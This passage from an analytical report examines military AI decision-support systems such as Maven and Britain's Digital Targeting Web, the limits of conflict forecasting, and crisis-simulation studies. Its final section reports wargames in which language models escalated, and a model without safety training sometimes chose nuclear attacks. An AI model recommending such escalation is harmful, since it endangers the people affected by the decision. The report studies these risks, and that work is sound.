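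By March 2026 every American combatant command, most of which cover a region of the world, used Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). CSIS estimated that the system had about 80,000 users. CSIS started from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and applied the claim by Palantir, the vendor, that the number doubles every six months, so the estimate's accuracy depends on that claim. The estimate also doesn't show how many people use Maven daily or for what.

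Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven was spreading to logistics, readiness, supply-chain and budget data, and that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. If units supply accurate records, the expansion could help commanders, who according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco know more about the enemy's tanks than about their own spare parts.

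DefenseScoop (2026) reported that on 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a formal programme, with its own steady funding, by the end of September. The order also moved oversight of the system from the agency that analyses satellite images to the Pentagon's AI office. The Pentagon declined to tell DefenseScoop how this handover differed from an earlier one in 2023, citing operations security. By August it had appointed a new programme director, according to DefenseScoop.

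Maven is now central to a larger American plan to link sensors, weapons and commanders across all the armed services. The budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system. In April 2025, however, Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the larger plan and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals.

### Twenty people against two thousand

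*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the Maven software. It reports that in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. Many people regard the older cell, which handled urgent targets, as the most efficient in American military history.

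Probasco, who later co-wrote *Beyond Targeting*, studied how soldiers and companies built Maven. Between June 2023 and February 2024, her team interviewed people from the corps, the Pentagon and the contractors, and watched one development exercise. She credits the corps with demonstrating the result. Where she reports it, she doesn't explain who measured the two cells or whether "performance" meant the number of targets, the time per target or something else. She also gives no error rate for either cell, so the comparison could look the same even if the smaller cell worked just as fast but chose the wrong building twice as often.

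The older cell also operated in a war, while the Scarlet Dragon exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. The headcounts may not cover the same work either. The figure of 20 counts only the targeting cell, not the people at the at least 21 software and AI companies that took part in developing Maven. It is also unclear how many of the 2,000 people in Iraq did jobs that the exercise didn't require.

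The comparison is still decent evidence that Maven removes a lot of clerical work. Without Maven, staff collect data, match weapons to targets and seek permission by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Soldiers told Probasco's team that one algorithm had performed worse when the weather changed, and that they worked with the developers to improve it. Army leaders hoped that units would eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people shared these decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

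CSIS concluded that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because people can check the labels, but it offers no measurements to support this. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. A rise in civilian deaths would not by itself show that the software was at fault, because heavier bombing alone can kill more people. Testing either view would require error rates for similar strikes with and without Maven.

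The 2026 war with Iran produced large strike totals but no such comparison. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance, and Al-Monitor could only assume that it had played a central part.

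Strike totals also depend on how many aircraft and missiles are available and how many targets staff had prepared in advance. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by the British campaign group Drone Wars UK, quotes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets. The officials said this work took days, compared with weeks or months in earlier wars. On the first day, American forces struck a building that housed a school.

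### American plans beyond Maven

In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared in a memo, the AI Acceleration Strategy, that the military would become an "AI-first warfighting force". The memo set out seven priority projects for the year, Tom's Hardware reported. One, Swarm Forge, is for swarms of autonomous drones. Another, Agent Network, is for using AI agents (programs that can carry out multi-step tasks) in work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

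A third project, GenAI.mil, gives the department's staff access to commercial chatbots. It may influence ministerial advice more than drone swarms do, because officials can use a chatbot to draft the kind of staff papers that Canter described. The memo is evidence of what Hegseth wanted the department to build, and its projects are at different stages.

Thunderforge is the American project closest to the planners' work in the border case. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, awarded the company Scale AI a contract to build a prototype, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. The system was meant to combine language models with simulations so that planners could draft options and test them against an opponent's likely moves. The American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific were to use it first.

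The award shows that the Pentagon wanted real planners to try Thunderforge, but not that any commander has relied on one of its plans in a crisis. The project is therefore best described as a trial.

### NATO's version

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that the software was bought for planning and that Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, intended to start using it within 30 days. In the United States, by contrast, Maven is known mainly for targeting. NATO staff then used it in the exercise STEADFAST DUEL 2025, which the Joint Warfare Centre, NATO's training centre in Norway, called a crucial step towards full operation.

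In March 2026 Vice Admiral James Morley told Janes, the defence publisher, that NATO had installed Maven at its supreme headquarters in Belgium and its joint command in the Netherlands. His own headquarters, Joint Force Command Norfolk, expected to start integrating it in April or May. He said NATO was "at the foothills of understanding" what the software could do.

Three months later, on 22 June, Maven reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability. The alliance announced this on 30 June, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. The agency that supplies NATO's computer systems had told the supreme headquarters that Maven met all its requirements. A separate security board had cleared it for the alliance's classified network, so staff may use it on real missions as well as in exercises. NATO still has to extend it to all the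 subordinate headquarters.

These approvals mean that the software does what NATO ordered and is secure enough to use, but they are not evidence that its recommendations are good. The Joint Warfare Centre's statement, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), contains no accuracy figures. It does describe a 2026 exercise in which trainers had Maven automate parts of the exercise script and the opposing side's responses. This saves trainers work, but inventing a plausible move for an imaginary enemy is much easier than correctly forecasting what a real one will do.

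NATO's version can run models from different companies, including Mistral AI in France and Meta in the United States. Its documented users are military headquarters and do not include the North Atlantic Council, which would decide how the alliance responds in the border case.

### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

In May 2025, Britain's government announced the Digital Targeting Web, a planned set of connected systems, along with about £1 billion of funding. It promised a first working version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. POST, the research office that briefs Parliament on science and technology, gives a hypothetical example of its use. A ground radar detects what may be an enemy tank. The software alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. Once the drone confirms the tank, the software matches it to the best weapon nearby.

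Parts of the web already exist. The army's Asgard system helps soldiers find and attack distant targets, and the army took a prototype to a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies to build decision-support software for Asgard, according to Computer Weekly.

Connecting the parts is harder. POST noted that the web depends on a wider programme to modernise military computing, which is behind schedule, and on an investment plan that the government has delayed. In November 2026, *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, judged that the project had strong foundations but gaps in implementation. Its recommendations included testing the connections at a realistic scale and giving the project's leaders more authority over budgets.

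In *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), the UK Ministry of Defence asks industry for software that can find data from satellites, drones, open sources and allies, and combine it into a single feed. The software should identify targets automatically and help staff plan courses of action. It should also keep a record of where each piece of information came from, which would help prevent double counting. The ministry does not yet have a system that meets all these requirements.

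Accounts differ on how much the web would leave to people. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in November 2026 on released slides that describe the web as "autonomous by default, human by exception". The Challenge Book requires people to stay in the loop for targeting decisions, with AI "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". But its guiding principles include "Assume automation; prove trust", and the book tells designers to plan for operations at machine speed.

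The two positions are compatible if "human by exception" refers only to moving and sorting data. A radar report would then reach headquarters without anyone forwarding it, and an officer would still decide whether to fire. The positions conflict if the slogan covers the decision to fire, because an officer would then step in only when something looked wrong. To tell which is meant, a reader would need to know which steps the slides count as exceptions.

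Outsiders have few ways to find out which defence ministries use such systems, or for which decisions. Overton (2026) argued in *Britain's military AI revolution* that secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors raise concerns about human control. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* lists three Royal Air Force programmes involving AI: Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. The Ministry of Defence refused to give any details about them.

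### Ukraine, Israel, India and China

Ukraine's Delta has been used more heavily than any other system described here. It puts drone video, satellite images, sensor readings and reports from troops on a shared map, so units can see what neighbouring units have found. One module, Target Hub, helps headquarters plan and direct fire. According to POST, Ukraine's digital ministry said Delta supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025.

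That figure comes from a government that is proud of its software, and "up to" suggests that it describes the busiest days. Even if it is exact, it counts all the strikes in which Delta played some part, including some that Ukrainian gunners would have made without it, perhaps more slowly. It is therefore good evidence that Delta is in heavy daily use, but weak evidence of how much difference it makes.

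Israel has used targeting software in Gaza on a large scale. Its military has confirmed using the Gospel, which analyses intelligence and recommends buildings and other sites to strike. The military says that an analyst examines each recommendation. Journalists have also reported on Lavender, which marks individuals as suspected militants. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that another tool, Fire Factory, takes a list of approved targets, calculates how much ammunition each one needs, assigns aircraft or drones, and proposes a schedule. These tools are used to decide what to strike and how, after the cabinet has decided to fight.

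India's defence ministry presented a surveillance system called Sanjay in January 2025. It combines reports from ground and aerial sensors, checks them, removes duplicates and sends a common picture to headquarters. It also feeds the Indian Army's decision-support system. The ministry planned to field it with brigades, divisions and corps between March and October that year. If the software removes duplicates reliably, it addresses one of the main ways data fusion goes wrong. However, the ministry's description is a supplier's account of what the system should do.

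Much of the public evidence about China comes from research papers, patents and tenders. These show what developers have tried or what the armed forces want to buy, but not what officers use. Besides the intelligence tools that Recorded Future found, one example is a virtual commander that Chinese military researchers described in 2024. It replaces a senior officer in simulated wargames, and the researchers confined it to the laboratory.

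Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in 2025 that software based on the language model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they estimated would take human planners 48 hours. Like the comparison of 20 people with 2,000, this is a developer's or user's measure of speed, and it doesn't show how many of the assessments were right.

Other countries are at an earlier stage, including Germany with its planned tool for analysing online material.

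### What reaches ministers

The British Challenge Book comes closest to describing software that advises a ministry. In one of its scenarios, a terrorist group has regained strength in the Levant, and "MoD decision makers" use software to look for weaknesses in the group's networks. The software presents violent and non-violent ways to exploit those weaknesses, compares their likely effects, and helps the users choose.

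This is closer to the minister's problem in the border case than ranking aircraft for a strike is. But the system still exists only as a written requirement, and all its options are targeting options. It would help officials decide how to damage the group's finances, for example, but would not help them assess whether a neighbouring government could be persuaded to arrest the group's leaders. In another Challenge Book scenario, the British commanders in a NATO force use software that combines satellite images with secret intelligence during a fast-moving crisis in Europe.

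Software can also influence ministers through the people who advise them. The US Joint Staff, which uses Maven, supports the president's principal military adviser. In Britain, according to Drone Wars UK, developers are building two AI projects, Spotter and Odyssey, for Defence Intelligence. Defence Intelligence's assessments help inform the ministry's decisions.

None of this shows how often machine output reaches a minister, or whether it changes a decision. AI support at this level may still be mostly an aspiration, as Blanchard and Bruun found, or governments may be using it a good deal in secret. Companies have a commercial reason to demonstrate how quickly their software finds a tank, but governments rarely publish the papers ministers read before deciding how to respond to a crisis.

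Even a government that wanted to measure this use might struggle, because officials may pass on a system's output without saying where it came from. For example, a general could include a vehicle count from Maven as one line in a president's briefing, or a civil servant could send a minister a chatbot's summary under their own name.

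## How reliable are machine warnings of a coming crisis?

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, began using a computer model to judge whether the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack. The fullest account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was released in 2015.

The model, RYAN, was named after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". It held 40,000 pieces of military, political and economic data, each with its own weight, and reportedly drew on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB staff kept the data up to date. The program combined the data into one number, Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. The experts considered the country safe at 60 and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 the figure had fallen to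 45. The Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, reportedly received results every month.

That number may have been roughly right. Similar American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the warheads it needed to achieve its war aims. The KGB's interpretation of the number was weaker. Its analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became strong enough, and they could not test that assumption by measuring strength.

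The board could not establish how much the model influenced Soviet leaders. A partly blacked-out passage mentions a pre-emptive strike within weeks if the figure fell below 40, but the board found no evidence of military plans based on the model. The board suspected that a scientific-looking number appealed to the leaders, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers.

### How an order to find signs can produce them

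In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers abroad to look for preparations for a nuclear attack. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) lists some of the tasks that followed, such as checking how much blood Western blood banks held and watching the heads of churches and banks. KGB officers in London counted the lights on late in the evening at the Ministry of Defence, as a possible sign that senior staff were planning an attack. Britain's current Chief of Defence Intelligence doubted that this was ever a good indicator (Jones, *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*, 2026).

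Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, described a vicious circle. Officers had to report alarming signs even if they didn't believe them, and the reports alarmed Moscow, which then demanded more.

Suppose 20 intelligence stations each notice ten odd things a month and normally report one. Headquarters then orders them to look for signs of war, and each station reports six. Headquarters now receives 120 reports a month instead of 20, although only the order has changed. To avoid mistaking the increase for a sign of war, it could ask for reports on uneventful nights too, because ten lit windows in a building at night mean little if there were also ten last month.

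Markus Wolf's *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984) records a visit to East Germany by the KGB general Lev Shapkin, who worried that the number of possible signs of an attack could mislead the KGB. The KGB did not show its list of indicators to officers in the field, partly to avoid boilerplate reports. Shapkin also noted that about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might come with few of these signs. The list could therefore produce many warnings in peacetime and hardly any before a war.

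The list eventually grew to 292 indicators, of which the East Germans said they could cover 226. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer who co-wrote *Forecasting Nuclear War*, found no indication that anyone had ranked the indicators or decided how many would amount to a warning. The computer model's weights applied to its data on national strength, and it is unclear whether observations such as lit windows were ever entered into it.

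Gordievsky's account may exaggerate how alarmist the reports were, at least in later years. The surviving monthly summaries, from 1986 to 1989, correctly describe a 1987 NATO nuclear exercise as a simulation. The KGB's last chairman dismissed RYAN as a stream of reports that no country was about to attack.

Modern software can create the same feedback loop. In the border case, a first warning might lead the government to order satellite images twice a day instead of once a week. The software would then find more tanks only because it had more images to search. If it added up sightings, it would show a growing build-up even if the number of tanks had not changed. Comparing tanks per image would avoid this error.

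### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Even a system with good data and no vicious circle will produce mostly false alarms if the event is rare enough. If a real crisis is coming in 1 of every 200 country-weeks (one country watched for one week), then 20,000 country-weeks contain 100 real crises and 19,900 quiet weeks. A system that catches 90 per cent of the crises and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the quiet weeks will raise 90 correct alarms and 995 false ones, so about 8 per cent of its alarms will be correct.

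A ministry that used this system to monitor 50 countries would get nearly three alarms a week, although real crises would occur only about once a month. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy, since the system gives the right answer in 18,995 of the 20,000 weeks, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.5 per cent of them.

An alarm that is right 8 per cent of the time is still useful. It means the risk is about 17 times higher than usual, which is enough for the ministry to have an analyst look into it but not to mobilise.

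| Change to the system | Alarms that are right | Crises missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8% | 10 |
| It catches every crisis | 9% | 0 |
| It wrongly flags 1% of quiet weeks | 31% | 10 |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of quiet weeks | 82% | 10 |
| A second, equally good system must agree | 62% | 19 |

Wrongly flagging fewer quiet weeks makes an alarm much more reliable, but catching more crises barely helps. Developers usually reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, which also makes the system miss more crises. The last row assumes that the two systems make independent errors. If both read the same news reports, as in the fusion example, they will often be wrong together.

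Warnings are also more likely to be right if the system is used only where trouble has already started. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, argues that the chance of war between two random countries is a useless base rate, because most pairs have nothing to fight about. He prefers a database of international crises, in which leaders saw a serious threat, had little time and faced a real possibility of fighting. Since 1945, 17 per cent of these crises have reached full-scale war. Serious clashes or war followed in 19 per cent of those that began with a non-violent military move, such as a mobilisation, and in 61 per cent of those that began with violence.

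If the border case counts as a crisis of this kind, 19 per cent is a better starting point than the 1 per cent assumed for all build-ups in the fusion example. The same three independent signals that raised 1 per cent to 56 per cent would raise 19 per cent to 97 per cent. But 97 per cent would be too high if those signals had helped convince leaders that there was a crisis, because the calculation would count them twice.

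With a base rate of 19 per cent, the system that catches 90 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would be right in about 81 per cent of its alarms. But its false alarm rate would probably be higher during a crisis, because crises that end peacefully also involve troop movements and threats. If it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of these peaceful cases, only about 35 per cent of its alarms would be right. A ministry therefore needs to know how well a system separates crises that lead to war from crises that don't, and it can't learn this from a test in which most of the cases are quiet countries.

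### What conflict forecasts get right

Researchers have measured the performance of public conflict forecasts in some detail. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run one of the best-known systems, VIEWS, which forecasts monthly deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. The UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service use it, and its director has trained NATO officials on it, according to The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026).

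The VIEWS team also runs contests. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, asked teams to forecast conflict deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. The thirteen teams that took part could forecast for whole countries, or for squares about 55 kilometres across in Africa and the Middle East.

Teams had to give a spread of possible death tolls, because one number can hide the main risk. An average forecast of 1.2 deaths might mean that one or two people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 99 per cent chance of no deaths and a 1 per cent chance of 120.

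The main measure, called the continuous ranked probability score, works as follows:

1. Take the average distance between the possible tolls in the forecast and the actual toll.
2. Take the average distance between pairs of possible tolls, and halve it.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. A perfect forecast scores zero, and higher scores are worse.

If a forecast is a single number, its score is the number of deaths it was off by. Because of the subtraction in step 3, forecasters do best by giving the spread of outcomes they actually expect.

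This score barely rewards a forecaster for warning of a rare outbreak. Suppose the 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths is right. A forecaster who gives that chance averages 1.188, while one who always predicts zero deaths averages 1.2, only 1 per cent worse. Zero is usually correct, since 87 per cent of months in the country data have no conflict deaths. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict a new war.

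PRIO reported that in February 2025, with the contest still running, a benchmark called Conflictology was ahead of every team in the rankings for both countries and squares. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), which describes one of the competing models, explains that this simple benchmark treats each monthly death toll from the previous 12 months as an equally likely forecast. If a place had ten months without deaths, one with 5 and one with 40, the benchmark gives a ten in twelve chance of no deaths. After twelve peaceful months it gives no chance of violence, so it could not have warned of an attack in the border case.

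In an earlier VIEWS contest to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models scored worse than a forecast of no change. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of violence in places that had been peaceful. However, the best individual models used complex methods and a lot of data.

Continuing violence is easier to predict because conflicts tend to recur and cluster in the same areas, as PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* noted. A war that killed 500 people last month provides a lot of data for forecasting the next, while a new war may depend on a decision that one leader hasn't made yet. PRIO reported that VIEWS forecast the most deaths in 2026 for countries with plenty of recent fighting, led by Ukraine with about 28,300.

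Users have noticed the same limit. Corrado Scognamillo, of the UN Development Programme's crisis-risk unit, told The Economist that his team found only three public models useful, and only once strife was under way. He considered all models unreliable for predicting new conflicts. Germany's defence ministry will soon have its own "prediction hub", which researchers at the armed forces' university in Munich are building and which also analyses images.

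Language models have sometimes done no better than simple statistics. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, two older models, whether conflict deaths would rise more than 30 per cent above the recent level over the next 30 days. The test covered 660 cases in 22 countries, and deaths rose that much in 132 cases. She gave the models only the country's name and the dates. For comparison, she trained a simple regression on data about recent violence that did not identify the country.

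In Nemkova's test of escalation forecasts, the regression model did best overall. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed five escalations that did happen, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that English-language media rarely cover. Both language models' predictions seemed to be based on the countries' reputations. Their overall scores fell when Nemkova added figures on recent violence to the prompts.

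These models are far behind current ones, so the test is poor evidence of what a ministry could buy today. More worryingly, her figures imply that the regression caught about 59 per cent of the escalations and wrongly flagged about a third of the other cases, so roughly 30 per cent of its alarms were right. Even that share was possible only because escalation was common, at 20 per cent of cases. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) reports a similar test with a rate of 21 per cent. If the regression made errors at the same rates where only 1 case in 200 was an escalation, fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be right.

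### Predictions that surface afterwards

Developers sometimes claim after a famous event that their software predicted it. For example, The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023) reported that a project called Conflict Forecast noticed a surge of military discussion in Russian media in April 2023, two months before the Wagner mercenary group mutinied. After the mutiny, a researcher on the project said the surge might have been a signal. But Russian media also had other reasons to discuss military matters, because Russia was fighting a large war and expecting a Ukrainian offensive.

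Claims that commercial tools foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 deserve the same caution. To support such a claim, a company would have to show a dated forecast from before the invasion that gave a probability and stated clearly what would happen. The date is especially important because American and British officials warned publicly of an invasion for weeks beforehand, and software that read the news could have picked up their warnings. The company would also have to publish its other forecasts from the same period. The tool's success with Ukraine would be much less impressive if it had also given high odds of invasion for nine countries that were not invaded.

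A prediction that passed these tests would still be a single success. It would show that the tool can correctly predict a new war, which is worth knowing given how poorly the academic models do, but it would not show how many false alarms a ministry should expect.

### General AI forecasters have caught up with people

Recent results from general forecasting contests are much more encouraging. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting website, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring 2026 round, but a year before that round the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs another test called ForecastBench, concluded in July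 2026 that AI models had probably matched superforecasters, people with outstanding records in such contests (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) objects to how ForecastBench uses questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which is already a good forecast. By August, 442 of the 527 forecasters it had tested had done worse than that price and none had reliably beaten it, so part of a good score may come from copying the market. The superforecasters hadn't reliably beaten the price either, so these results are no reason to prefer human forecasters.

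On public questions, a defence ministry should take a good AI forecast about as seriously as a good human one. For example, a current system may well do better than a busy analyst at predicting whether a neighbouring country's parliament will approve a mobilisation law by March. It is harder to say how far this skill extends to predicting a secret military plan.

The writer of a contest question has already noticed what might happen, but a warning system has to pick out the dangerous border from hundreds of quiet ones. Contest questions also tend to have public data behind them, and often a market price or other people's forecasts. A carmaker will eventually publish how many cars it delivered and seldom plants false evidence about the number, whereas a government planning a surprise attack hides its preparations and may fake signs of peace. Military intelligence can reveal some of this, so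 a ministry's own system could have better information than any public forecaster, but it could also receive more convincing deceptions.

Ministries also find it hard to learn from past warnings. Forecasting contests settle hundreds of questions within months, whereas a country may face a serious threat of invasion once in a generation. If a warning leads the government to send reinforcements and the neighbour backs down, it will look like a false alarm, even though the neighbour would otherwise have attacked.

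### When a precaution alarms the other side

A warning can also start trouble where there was none. As the RSIS commentary pointed out, leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to decide what a warning means. Raising readiness can seem sensible even when they don't know whether the neighbour will attack. The neighbour then has to interpret their troop movements. Extra surveillance may look like a search for targets, and consultations with allies may look like the start of a coalition.

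In the border case, the government might send two battalions to the river after a false alarm. The neighbour, which really was holding an exercise, sees them arrive and keeps its brigades in place when the exercise ends. The government's software counts the brigades' continued presence as new evidence and raises its estimate of the likelihood of an attack, although the government's own precaution caused them to stay. If the neighbour has similar software, both estimates can rise together. The system could avoid some of this error if it recorded the government's own moves and checked whether they might explain what the neighbour did next.

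In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* reports that the Soviet government knew the exercise was routine, but that some of the activity matched signs that later appeared in the KGB's catalogue. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board believed that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert in response, and that the United States may have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles disagrees because he found that the alert began and ended before the exercise did.

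The American officers in charge of the exercise saw signs of unusual Soviet readiness and did nothing. The board thought they were right, but said they had relied on instinct because nobody had told them what the Soviet moves might mean. If they had raised their own alert level, Soviet officers would have had another sign to report to Moscow.

Doing nothing can also be a mistake, so the board wanted intelligence estimates to give both the probability of each explanation and the harm that wrongly rejecting it could cause. A similar comparison could be applied to machine warnings. If a system is right in 8 per cent of its alarms, it gives about eleven false alarms for each real one, so a precaution is worth taking after every alarm only if it does at least eleven times as much good in a real crisis as harm in a false one.

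Another satellite pass easily meets that standard because it costs little and the neighbour may never notice, but moving battalions to the river might not meet it. RSIS suggests asking four questions before acting on a warning: whether the other side will see the response, whether the government can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it closes off options too early. A government could sort its precautions by these questions before a crisis, so that a weak alarm triggers only quiet, reversible steps.

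## How sound are the responses that the models recommend?

Recommendations are harder to grade than forecasts because nobody learns what the rejected responses would have led to. If a system often gives a 30 per cent chance of attack, an evaluator can check whether attacks followed about 30 per cent of those forecasts. To grade a recommendation to send troops, an evaluator could compare past crises in which governments sent troops with those in which they didn't, but this can mislead because governments are more likely to send troops when they already expect trouble.

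People also disagree about what counts as a good result. If the neighbour in the border case withdraws in return for a promise that NATO will hold no more exercises nearby, one minister may think the deal avoided a war while another thinks it rewarded blackmail. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) put 400 foreign-policy scenarios to seven language models in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, but did not mark the answers right or wrong because such decisions often have no objectively correct answer.

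Researchers have therefore asked narrower questions, such as whether a plan would work and how often a model recommends force.

### The Air Force's tests of battle plans

The US Air Force has published the most direct comparison of plans made by people and plans made by software. In 2025 it held three contests in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the first, in April, participants had to develop working battle management software, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

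The second sprint, in July, was about choosing an aircraft and a weapon for each target. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, developers watched crews work without AI and designed tools to suit them. Human-only crews then competed against crews that had the tools. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that led the sprints, said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. But some of the software's options would not have worked; for example, it might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Claude thought people would have to check for such mistakes "for the foreseeable future".

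The official account, Henley's (2025) *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more favourable. It reported that the machines generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, a much bigger gap than the general's ten against three. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The U.S. Air Force rated the software about as accurate as people. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent.

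Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. At 70 per cent validity, 90 of those would not work. A crew could not check all 300 during a battle, so it would probably look only at the few the software ranked highest. An average over all 300 does not show how good those few are.

The third sprint, in September, involved more complicated plans, such as moving aircraft to other bases or combining a strike with cyber and refuelling support. American, Canadian and British operators tested tools from seven development teams. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce their options, 48 per cent of which were viable and tactically valid. The best class of software took less than a minute and reached 97 per cent.

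That gap is too large to dismiss, but the comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training does not typically cover this kind of scenario. The operators were therefore dealing with an unfamiliar situation, although they might well face one in a real crisis too. Weather had caused problems for the software in July, but this time it mattered only when organisers announced an effect such as a closed airfield.

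Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, does not say who judged the options or whether the judges knew which came from software. She also gives no score for plans that operators finished with the software's help, although the Air Force intends to use it that way. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

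The Air Force planned more sprints for 2026. The 2025 results are good evidence that software can draft workable tactical plans much faster than people, and perhaps better ones, but not that those plans are wise. A plan to bomb the railhead in the border case could have enough fuel, the right weapons and a clear route, and still start an unwanted war.

### Early crisis simulations

Researchers have tested language models' judgement by putting them in imaginary crises and recording how far they escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested each of five models ten times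 in each of three scenarios.

All five models escalated to some extent, sometimes suddenly, and none showed a significant tendency to de-escalate. Nuclear attacks were rare. In the scenario that began without a conflict, they made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none in any scenario. The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose them about 7 per cent of the time.

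The scoring made escalation easy to find. A peaceful step took 2 points off a country's score, a show of strength added 4, a violent act added 28 and a nuclear one added 60. A country that made one peace offer and one show of strength on the same day would score 2. Rivera and colleagues treated positive scores as a sign of escalation, though another analyst might have seen ordinary diplomacy. They warned that their prompts, which gave some countries conflicting goals, had probably affected the results.

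No people played that game, so it could not show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with human experts in *Human vs. Machine*. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams, each of which advised the US president during a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated similar teams.

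GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use a new AI weapon for targeting.

The experts escalated too. Halfway through the game, an American weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Human teams that had begun with de-escalatory actions still had a 65 per cent chance of taking aggressive ones afterwards, compared with 73 to 86 per cent for the simulated teams. With only 48 human teams, some of that difference could be luck. Without the human results, readers might have assumed that only models turn aggressive.

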